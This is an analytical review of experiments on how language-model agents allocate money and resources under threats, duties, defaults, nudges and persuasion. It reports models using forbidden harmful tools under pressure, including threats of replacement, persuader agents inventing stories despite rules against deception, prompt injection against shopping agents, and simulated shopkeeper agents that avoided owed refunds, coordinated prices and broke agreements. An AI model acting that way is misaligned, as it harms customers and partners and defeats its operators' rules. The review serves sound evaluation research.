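The results for harmful products are worse. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 promoted payday loans in 71% of trials. In their replication, Maier and colleagues gave models payday lenders as sponsors and a user in financial distress. They counted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting the loans in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Their count includes any reply that mentions a lender or a payday loan, even one that warns against it. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The true rate of promotion is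 probably still very high.

### Moral duties against payoffs

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave models a duty that costs them money. Their test, MoralSim, covers nine models from 2024 and early 2025 and uses two repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, which is not an allocation. In the public goods game, each player divides a sum between itself and a shared pool, which the software multiplies and splits equally.

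Suppose two players have $100 each and the multiplier is 1.5. If both contribute everything, each ends up with $150. If only one contributes, that player ends up with $75 and the other with $175. A player gets back only 75 cents for each dollar contributed, so each earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the other does.

Backmann and colleagues ran a neutral version and three versions in which contributing meant fulfilling a moral duty, either honouring a contract with a business partner, protecting users' privacy or making a product environmentally safe. The table shows the average cooperation rate across both games.

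| Model | Neutral | With a moral duty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when the story included a duty, and the average cooperation rate rose from 17% to 41%. This is a sensible response, not a sign of susceptibility, because the duty gives the choice consequences for other people. But the models still often chose the profitable option, which is worrying. Qwen3 did so more than 90% of the time, even though the prompt never told it to maximise profit.

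Models were most cooperative when they had a contract with a partner and least cooperative when users' privacy was at stake. This may be because the other player was a partner in the first story and a competitor in the second. If so, the models gave more weight to their relationship with the other player than to harm to outsiders, which would be a bad trait in an official who allocates public money.

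Some runs also had a survival rule, which ended the simulation if the model's payoff fell too low. Unlike the mayor's dismissal, this threat was real within the game. Every model cooperated less under the rule, but the effect was fairly small compared with other factors. Backmann and colleagues estimated how much each factor helped to predict cooperation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the survival rule accounted for 14% of the total, compared with 37% for the other player's behaviour. The survival rule accounted for 8% for DeepSeek-R1 and was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

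Backmann and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed cooperation by just 1.8 percentage points on average. They tested this only on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in two configurations with three paraphrases each.

### Pressure to use a forbidden tool

The largest test of pressure, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), does not involve allocation. It gives models a job and two simulated software tools for completing it, one safe and one that the instructions clearly forbid as harmful. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gain power.

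The safe tool always returns an error and a note that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. The pressure takes one of six forms, including deadlines, financial losses and weaker oversight. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

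According to Scale AI, the data company that helped develop the benchmark, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest under pressure, at 79%. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest under pressure, and about 2% without it. When asked directly, the models called the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the result.

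Pressure may not explain all of the rise in failures either. A run without pressure gives the model up to 12 turns, while a run with pressure gives it up to 156, and one use of the forbidden tool at any point counts as a failure. If every model had an 18.6% chance of failing in each of the 13 rounds, 93% of runs would end in failure even if the messages had no effect. That figure is too high because the real risk is concentrated in certain models and scenarios, but repeated opportunity could still produce a good part of the rise. Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often begins as soon as the pressure does, which is evidence of a real effect. Sending 12 neutral reminders instead would help show how much of the rise is due to pressure.

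The tools' names had as large an effect as the pressure did. Under pressure, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, even though the descriptions and warnings stayed the same.

Two of the six kinds of pressure resemble the mayor's threat and promise. In one, messages warn the agent that the organisation may replace or restrict it, and in the other they offer it more influence, authority and recognition. Both increased the use of forbidden tools. The offer is close to a bribe, except that it comes from the agent's superiors. A bribe in an allocation task would come from a recipient, such as a grant applicant who promises the model a bigger role in return for a larger award. To test for bribery, an experimenter could compare that promise with the same applicant's plain request for more money, and with an equal promise from someone who has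 no stake in the result.

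## Defaults, suggestions and small changes of wording

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that a number already filled in on a form changes many models' choices, sometimes completely. Such a number gives a model much less reason to change a decision than a threat, promise or duty does, since the model can usually overwrite it without penalty.

### Pre-filled answers in two group games

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model played one of four group members and made a single decision without learning what the others did.

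In the resource game, each member takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. If the group takes X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X. The group does best when everyone takes 11.5 tokens and earns about 13.2, but any one member could then earn more by taking more. When everyone takes about 18.4 tokens, nobody can gain by changing alone, but each member earns only about 8.5. At 23 tokens each, the tokens are worth nothing, and beyond that everyone loses.

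In the contribution game, each member has 50 units and can put up to 30 into a public account. If the group contributes at least 60, everyone keeps their private account in full. Otherwise everyone loses 90% of it. An equal share of the target is 15. (The paper's main text describes slightly different payoffs, but these are the ones in the published prompt.)

The baseline prompt ends there. The other prompts add a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by a sentence that lets the model change the number.

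### Net pull

To measure the effect of a pre-filled number d, Montero-Porras and colleagues calculate its net pull:

net pull = P(model chooses d when d is pre-filled) − P(model chooses d at baseline)

Suppose a model at baseline takes 26 tokens with probability 0.05 and 18 tokens with probability 0.60. If pre-filling 26 raises the probability of 26 to 0.62, the net pull is 0.57. If pre-filling 18 raises the probability of 18 to 0.84, the net pull is 0.24. A net pull of 0 means the default did not change how often the model chose that number, and a negative net pull means the model chose it less often.

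Net pull can never exceed one minus the baseline probability. In the example, the maximum was 0.95 for 26 and 0.40 for 18, so both defaults reached 60% of their maximum, even though one net pull was more than twice the other. In the paper's resource game, defaults that conflicted with a model's usual favourite had an average net pull of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for defaults that matched it. Some of that gap arises because the favourite has a higher baseline probability and therefore a lower maximum net pull.

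The same problem affects the comparison between many options and few. When the researchers allowed only 0, 15 or 30 instead of every whole number up to 30, net pull fell in both games. They suggest this happened because each of three options looks better justified than each of 31. That may be right, but the baseline probabilities of three options add up to 1, so their average net pull cannot exceed two-thirds. With 31 options, the baseline probability of choosing a number like 26 can be close to zero, which leaves much more room for it to rise.

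### Token probabilities in place of repeated runs

The researchers took these probabilities directly from the model's token probabilities rather than estimating them by asking each question many times. When a model writes 26 as two tokens, they multiply the probability that the reply starts with 2 by the probability that 6 comes next. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, the model answers 26 with probability 0.6.

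This saves a lot of work, because estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 draws, and the resource game alone has 25 versions of the prompt for each model.

Measuring the probability of each answer this way requires the model to answer immediately. If it reasoned first, the probabilities would depend on the particular reasoning it wrote. The researchers therefore turned reasoning off in the GPT models and told every model to return only its choice. They left out Claude and Gemini because they could not get token probabilities from them. For the remaining models, they could see only the five most likely tokens at each position, and they excluded results where the visible answers covered less than 90% of the probability.

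### Four sentences around the same number

The table gives the average net pull for each way of introducing the number.

| Wording | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "pre-selected for you; you can change it" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests" it; "choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

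The "shown by default" wording had the smallest effect in both games. Montero-Porras and colleagues attribute this to its permissive tone. But all four wordings are permissive, and the last two end with almost the same invitation yet still differ by 0.28 in the resource game. The effect may therefore depend on whether "the system" recommends a number or the number merely appears.

Individual models can change far more than the averages do. If everyone in the group took 26 tokens, everyone would end with a loss. With 26 pre-filled, Qwen3.5 took 26 with probability 0.90 when the prompt called the number "pre-filled" and 0.00 when the prompt said it was "shown by default". Llama 3.3 almost never took 26 under any wording. It took 18 with probability 0.99 or higher under three wordings and 0.00 under "shown by default". GPT-5.1 took 26 with probability 0.92 or higher under all four wordings.

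The permissive wording is not a reliable defence. It raised GPT-5.4 nano's probability of taking 26 from 0.33 under the "pre-selected" wording to 0.71, and its probability of taking 18 from 0.73 to 0.96.

The researchers' per-model averages don't support their conclusion that the strength of a default depends more on wording than on the choice of model. In the resource game, differences between models account for about 38% of the variance in net pull and differences between wordings for about 33%. In the contribution game, the figures are 61% and 11%. These calculations are rough because some results are missing. Most of the remaining variance, which is nearly 30% in each game, comes from models responding differently to the same sentence. This supports the researchers' narrower conclusion that testing a model with one wording cannot show that it resists defaults.

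Models responded more than people to the cooperative default and less to the selfish one. In an earlier human version of the resource game, people took 14.4 tokens on average without a default. Pre-filling 11 (the cooperative default) lowered this by 1.5 in the first round, and pre-filling 23 (the selfish default) raised it by 5.4. The models' averages moved by 5.5 and 3.3 respectively.

### Hidden prizes and four kinds of nudge

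A nudge is a change in how options appear that leaves people free to choose any of them. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game that psychologists had designed to study nudges. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds an unknown number of each type of prize, and the player knows what each type is worth. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 185. The player can spend points, usually 2 at a time, to reveal how many prizes of one type a basket holds. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

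The researchers tested four nudges:

- **Default:** the game opens by offering the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth.
- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket and reveals one of its high counts for free, either before or after the player chooses.
- **Highlighting:** looking at one randomly chosen type of prize costs 1 point instead of 3.
- **Free information:** the game starts with six counts visible. In the best version, a model of human decision-making picks three of them to be as useful as possible.

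People chose the default basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% when the game presented it as the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time. People accepted 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of the late ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3-mini only 7%.

When the cheap prize was not the most valuable one, people still looked at it first 57% of the time. Eight models did so 83% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on the default, the suggestions or this test.

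Not all of these gaps are errors. Highlighting a prize lowers the cost of looking at it, so it isn't strictly a cue. When looking costs a third as much, a slightly less valuable prize can be the better one to check. Cherep and colleagues argue that the timing of a suggestion should not matter because it doesn't change the basket's value. But a player who has already paid to find a good basket has more reason to reject a random one, so it is sensible to accept fewer late suggestions and harder to defend accepting most of them.

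Giving players free information tests whether they can use a helpful nudge. People's average score rose from 163 points when the free counts were chosen at random to 175 when they were the most useful ones, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o mini scored between 130 and 138 in every version, so a model can evidently be very easy to nudge and still make poor use of good information.

Prompting did little to reduce the models' sensitivity to nudges. Most remained more sensitive than people even when the researchers asked them to think step by step or showed them 12 games that people had played. Giving reasoning models a larger reasoning budget worked better. GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time with minimal reasoning. With a medium budget, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose it less often than people did. For GPT-5, the medium budget cost more than 100 times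 as much as minimal reasoning.

### When a default carries information

Taking the default basket without looking was an excellent strategy. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the four models that always took it earned 179.5 points on average, compared with about 175 for people. GPT-5 earned 167 in games without a default, where it had to search for itself. The rule that set the default counted every prize and used up no points, so it was hard to beat by spending points to see a few of them.

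The 2025 version also reports that most models accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. The same was true of people, though they accepted it less often overall. Neither the models nor the people had paid to look inside the baskets at that point in the game, so they had little way to tell whether the default was the best one.

In general, a decision-maker should keep a default if

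expected value of the default > expected value of one's own choice − cost of making it

How closely a model should keep to a default depends heavily on where the default came from. Suppose a grant form is already filled in with last year's awards, which an expert panel set after reading every application. A model with only a summary of each project would do well to stay close to those figures. If the figures are instead placeholders from a software template, the model should ignore them. If the operator entered them as a starting point, keeping them may be ordinary steerability.

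The two games are at opposite ends of this range. The default basket was informative, although models that accepted it automatically might have accepted a bad one too. In the resource game, there was no good reason to choose the number 26. But the prompt didn't say where the number came from, and "the system" could be anyone, so a model might reasonably guess that somebody had chosen it for a reason.

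An experimenter could separate good judgement from automatic acceptance by keeping the suggested number the same and changing its stated source. A model that uses defaults sensibly should follow the number more often when it is described as the average of an expert panel than as the output of a random number generator, and a model that follows it equally often in both cases is susceptible to defaults.

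### Agents that shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop. The agents were given two product pages and asked to put the better product in the cart. The software inserted a line under one product's title, for example that the product was a best seller or that experts recommended it. The study covers 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 80,000 trials. For comparison, 30 people made 1,500 of the same choices.

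The added lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, and the order in which they viewed the products shifted them by 4 points. The agents often responded three to ten times as strongly as people to order, price, ratings and the added lines, with the largest effects above 90 points.

Some of the ten lines, such as free shipping, a free second item or a ban on returns, change what the buyer gets, so an agent should take them into account. "Best seller" is a better test of whether wording alone sways the agent, though popularity may still be weak evidence of quality. An average over all ten lines mixes sensible responses with susceptibility to wording.

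*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each of the 3,600 agents picked one product from six categories in a simulated grocery shop. The shop preselected a product for some agents and gave others a nudge based on social influence. Both nudges changed the agents' choices.

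High reasoning made the agents less likely to follow the default, mainly in the larger models, but more responsive to the social nudge, mainly in the smaller ones. An operator who turns reasoning on to make an agent less likely to follow defaults may also make it more responsive to social nudges.

Sellers have a reason to use these effects. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean changes that influence AI agents without making choices noticeably harder for people. They studied over six million Etsy listings and found that those created after ChatGPT's release contained more information that a language model could use to choose between products. Sellers may be deliberately optimising their listings for language models, but they may also just be copying successful ones.

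### The selection and order of posts

A search engine or feed often determines what an agent reads. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of this by showing models 50 synthetic posts about remote work and then asking them to choose an office-first, hybrid or remote-first company policy. None of the posts contained instructions to the model.

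Llama 3.2 3B chose remote-first in all 50 runs when the posts were balanced or mostly favoured remote work. When the posts mostly favoured the office, it chose hybrid in 34 of 50 runs. Usman also kept the same 50 posts and put either the office posts or the remote posts last, but the average answer changed by only 0.06 of a step on the three-step scale, which was not significant. Gemma 4 e4b chose hybrid in all 300 trials, whatever posts it was given.

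This result comes from one question put to two small models, so it does not show that order never matters. Order did affect the shopping agents' choices, and they were comparing only two products.

Usman points out that changing a decision in response to relevant evidence is normally good behaviour. The danger is that an agent treats a one-sided selection of evidence as representative. Warning models that the ranking might have over-represented one viewpoint did not reliably reduce the effect.

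A short test can identify the models at risk. Usman showed three further families of open models five posts from one side or the other, recorded the change in six decisions, and then repeated the comparison with 45 different posts. Results from the short test predicted those from the longer one, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The short test flagged no model wrongly but missed four of the 13 cases with a substantial effect, so a model that passes may still be swayed by more posts. Three GPT-5.6 agents running in OpenAI's Codex software showed no significant shift on any single decision when shown 45 posts.

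### The word "fair"

Wording can also change the standard a model applies. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in the position of a recipient. In the standard story, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model judges its own share. The researchers asked the model either whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate, and counted a refusal to swap as approval. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who saw the same cases.

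| Respondent | Finds the share acceptable | Declines to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

These are different questions, so a model can answer them differently and still be consistent. In one case, the respondent's share is worth $58 of a $241 total, and another pirate's is worth $93. Someone could find $58 acceptable, since it is close to a quarter of the total, and still prefer $93. The choice of question made very little difference to the answers of GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected most shares either way.

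Models also approved of fewer divisions when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable", and when it mentioned the whole "allocation" instead of the model's own "share". The advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to the word "fair". Turning the pirates into siblings or refugees, or telling the model to be generous or selfish, had no consistent effect across models. The currency trade did make generous models keep their money, but it hid the fact that money was being shared.

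Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When deciding whether to swap, the models mostly considered their own gain, unless nobody had a better bundle to offer. When judging whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether they would prefer someone else's, if they knew how the other pirates valued their shares. If they could see only their own share, they usually checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. The way an operator phrases the question can therefore set the standard of fairness without the operator realising it.

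Cookson and colleagues show how an operator might choose a wording deliberately. Besides the plain request for fairness and the purely mathematical version, they tried a prompt that defined their fairness test exactly but still described it as a kind of fairness. With this prompt, all three 2024 models came closer to meeting the test than with the plain request. But their results still got worse as some people valued the goods much more than others, which meant that fairness reduced total benefit by more. With the purely mathematical prompt, two of the three models did not show this decline.

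The story around the task again mattered little. Dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams gave almost the same results as dividing objects among people. The size of the problem mattered more. When there were exactly as many objects as people, the models were more likely to give each person one object, even when this wasted value.

A mathematical objective helps only if the operator already knows which standard it wants, and many public programmes have never had to specify one.

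## Persuasion by people and agents who want the resource

Grant applicants explain why they deserve the money, and suppliers praise their own goods. A model that allocates resources has to read what they write, although they stand to gain from the decision and have no authority over the model. This is the case closest to lobbying. In the mayor experiment, by contrast, the operator wrote the threats and promises.

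Researchers have mostly studied parts of the problem separately, in experiments where a model defends its own money, weighs advice on questions with known answers, runs a shop or buys a meal.

### Talking a model out of $100

In *AREG* (Adversarial Resource Extraction Game), Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) had eight models play against each other in January 2026. One model, the holder, has just won $100 in a lottery. Its prompt allows spending on something worthwhile but gives priority to keeping the winnings. The other model, the persuader, plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser and has ten turns to get the money. It is told about the $100 but can't see how much is left, and its instructions forbid threats, pressure and deception.

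After each reply, a third model records any new payment. It counts only cash that the holder clearly hands over immediately, so an offer to pay "if you prove it" counts as zero. The researchers checked 45 transcripts by hand and found no mistakes. Every model played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games.

The scoring adapts the Elo system from chess. Each model has one rating for persuasion and another for resistance, and both start at 1,500. If S is the share of the $100 that the persuader obtains and E is the share that the ratings predict, the persuader's new rating is

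R′ = R + 24 × (S − E)

In the standard Elo formula, the persuader's expected score is E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the holder's resistance rating minus the persuader's persuasion rating. If the ratings are equal, E is 0.5, and a persuader that gets $20 loses 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 points, which the holder gains.

| Model | Persuasion | Resistance | Games in which it paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
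| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 1646 | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 1600 | 11% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1354 | 1550 | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1357 | 1502 | 6% |

All eight models have a higher rating for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average, and Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that defence has a systematic advantage. But the gap mostly reflects the average payment. The rating formula predicts that persuaders will get $50 when ratings are equal. They got about $20, so the ratings had to move apart, and a gap of 216 points corresponds to a payment of about $22. If the holders had paid $60 on average, the persuasion ratings would have been higher than the resistance ratings.

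Models holding the money gave at least some of it away in about 70% of games, despite the instruction to prioritise keeping it. On average, GPT-5.2 lost $4 and Mixtral lost $37.

Sakhawat and Sadab also argue that persuading and resisting are largely separate abilities. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first in persuasion and fifth in resistance, and GPT-5.2 ranked the other way around. The rank correlation between the two ratings is 0.33, which is not significant. But with only eight models, it would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real link. The ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings instead of their order, is 0.63, so the two abilities may well go together.

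### Gradual requests and demands for proof

Persuaders that obtained three or more payments took 61% of the money on average, compared with 22% for those that made a single request. Sakhawat and Sadab describe the gradual approach as 2.8 times as effective. But they define it by the number of payments the holder agreed to, so a persuader that asked for small sums three times and got nothing does not count as gradual. The average payment was $20, so three payments would come to $60 and one to $20. The ratio would therefore be about the same even if asking gradually made no difference. A fair test would tell some persuaders to ask gradually and others to ask once, and count all the failures.

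The researchers also compared what holders wrote with how much they lost. Holders that asked for proof or credentials tended to lose less (the rank correlation with successful defence was 0.38). Those that stalled also tended to lose less (0.18), while those that flatly refused tended to lose slightly more (−0.14).

The results do not show that saying no is harmful, because a holder under heavy pressure has more occasions to refuse. GPT-5.2 may also ask for proof often but resist for other reasons. The scoring favours demands for proof, because it counts an offer that depends on proof as an offer of nothing.

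The holder cannot check the proof. In the transcripts the researchers read, persuaders often invented names, organisations and stories of distress, although their instructions ruled out deception. Asking for credentials in this game mainly delays the payment. It could be much more useful in a real grants office, where somebody can look up a charity's registration.

Payments tended to be larger when persuaders offered the holder something in return (0.21) and smaller when they appealed to authority (−0.16). Offering something in return is the closest thing to a bribe in the game, though it could also be an ordinary sale.

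The game's results don't show whether a holder that gave was generous or gullible. Almost all the successful persuaders asked for donations, and the holder was free to support a good cause. Because the causes are imaginary, there is no way to judge which donations were foolish.

### Advisers who argue for a wrong answer

Questions with known answers avoid that problem. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding model a multiple-choice question and the opinions of five other models. Some of these advisers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the models date from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one test used o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons before answering.

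The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about race and ethnicity from a test of social bias. Each question comes with a short passage, which contains the answer for half of the questions. For the rest, the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. GPT-4o played all the misleading advisers.

| Misleading advisers (of five) | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer missing | o4-mini, answer missing |
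|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 79 | 88 | 88 | 67 |
| 4 | 60 | 83 | 47 | 55 |
| 5 | 52 | 72 | 24 | 28 |

Two misleading advisers had almost no effect on these models, but three, a majority, had a large effect. Weaker models such as Qwen2.5 7B began to do worse with just one misleading adviser.

The decider is partly doing as it is told, since the prompt asks it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and its standing instructions tell it to combine their views into one conclusion. Following a majority is also often sensible, because honest advisers who agree are usually right. Doing so is much harder to justify when the passage contains the answer, yet o4-mini still got 28% of those questions wrong against five misleading advisers. It did considerably better than GPT-4o on these questions. When the answer was missing, it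 did only slightly better with five misleading advisers and worse with three. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the model has something to check the advice against.

Ko and colleagues used model size to study expertise. They did not tell the decider who its advisers were, so any effect had to come from the advisers' text. With three misleading advisers, Qwen2.5 7B answered 75% of the bias questions correctly when the advisers were copies of itself, 70% when they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B and 67% when they were GPT-4o. More capable models presumably write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. On exam questions, though, Qwen2.5 14B misled the 7B model more than GPT-4o did, and the researchers suspect that models are more easily persuaded by others from the same family. By contrast, *Among Them* (2025), which tested eight models in a game of deception, found that larger models were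 no more persuasive than smaller ones.

The length of misleading advice had a narrower effect than the paper's summary suggests. When a single misleading adviser wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by nine or ten points on bias questions whose answer was in the passage. Accuracy barely changed when the passage didn't contain the answer, and it fell by less than two points on exam questions. Longer advice can also include more arguments, so length itself may not be the cause.

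Longer messages were associated with fewer wins in *Among Them* and with slightly smaller payments in the extraction game, although the result for payments was not significant. These results do not necessarily contradict Ko and colleagues, because failing to persuade may lead a persuader to write more. Ko and colleagues set the length in advance, so their experiment is better evidence of the effect of length, at least for the two Qwen models they tested.

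They also told groups of three misleading advisers to stress credibility, logic or emotion. None of these styles consistently lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, and occasionally it rose. For Qwen2.5 14B, the appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy on exam questions. All three styles lowered its accuracy on bias questions when the passage didn't contain the answer, by up to seven points, but none did when the passage contained it. The comparison understates the effect of rhetoric, because the advisers in the supposedly neutral condition already had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, faking authority if necessary.

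### A shopkeeper and its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

Customers talked the model into issuing numerous discount codes, and many then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the model agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days. Anthropic suggests that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests.

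The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, as the shopkeeper. The shop became better at ordinary business and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second Claude agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve financial decisions.

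The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite the chief executive.

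These figures don't isolate the effect of the newer models, because so much else changed at the same time. Many customers, for example, had grown tired of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper accepted this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job.

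Later evidence comes from simulations by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, in which suppliers may try to exploit the model. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted suppliers too much, and it once paid one before receiving an order specification. Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more, but TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. Vending Times (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

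The newer Claude models are evidently harder to exploit in these simulations, but they succeeded partly by treating other parties badly. A shopkeeper that refuses a refund it owes is no fairer than one that gives needless discounts. Likewise, a benefits system would be no fairer if it became harder to fool by rejecting valid claims.

### Agents that buy from persuasive sellers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses, such as restaurants. Each customer wants particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price. In the paper of the same name, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) define the customer's utility as

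utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $20, a suitable one at $18 gives the customer a net gain of $40 − $18 = $22, while an unsuitable one at the same price is a loss of $18.

The researchers added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about competitors. They also tried prompt injection, in which an outsider disguises text as an instruction to the model. The utility formula doesn't include awards or popularity, so an agent that favours a business because of them is susceptible to manipulation.

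Microsoft reports that none of these tactics changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, although the model is labelled Sonnet 4.5 in the accompanying chart. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the most aggressive prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b sent every payment to the manipulative business under prompt injection. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, both small open models, also paid it more often when it claimed awards or popularity.

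Agents that resisted false claims could still choose carelessly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer it received 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-4o 100%. These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 choices. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lying. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with more options, with total customer utility falling from about 1,800 to 600 when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100.

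### When the plea is also the evidence

The designers of the simulated market could decide that awards were irrelevant. In a real market, a genuine award gives some information about the food, and a hygiene warning may be true. Deciding which claims to ignore is harder in public allocation, because claimants often know things about their own situation that nobody else does, and an allocator that ignored everything they wrote could not allocate by need.

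How much a claim should count depends on who else would make it. Suppose one in five applicants to a hardship fund is about to be evicted. If 90% of those applicants mention eviction, and 10% of the others falsely do so, the probability that an applicant who mentions it is telling the truth is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Now suppose the others learn that the model responds to this claim, and 60% of them start making it. The probability falls to 27%, although the sentence on the form is the same. The text alone therefore can't determine the right response. The model also needs information about how often such claims are true, or a way to check this one.

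An experimenter can try to separate the effects of facts and rhetoric by varying them independently. In this invented example, the figures are average awards in dollars to the same applicant.

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction mentioned | 400 | 460 |
| Eviction not mentioned | 250 | 370 |

Mentioning the eviction adds $150 with plain wording and $90 with persuasive wording, an average of $120. Persuasive wording adds $60 when the applicant mentions the eviction and $120 otherwise, an average of $90. An operator would want the model to respond to the eviction but not to the persuasive wording. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 14B. Rhetoric could change its answers only when the passage did not settle the question.

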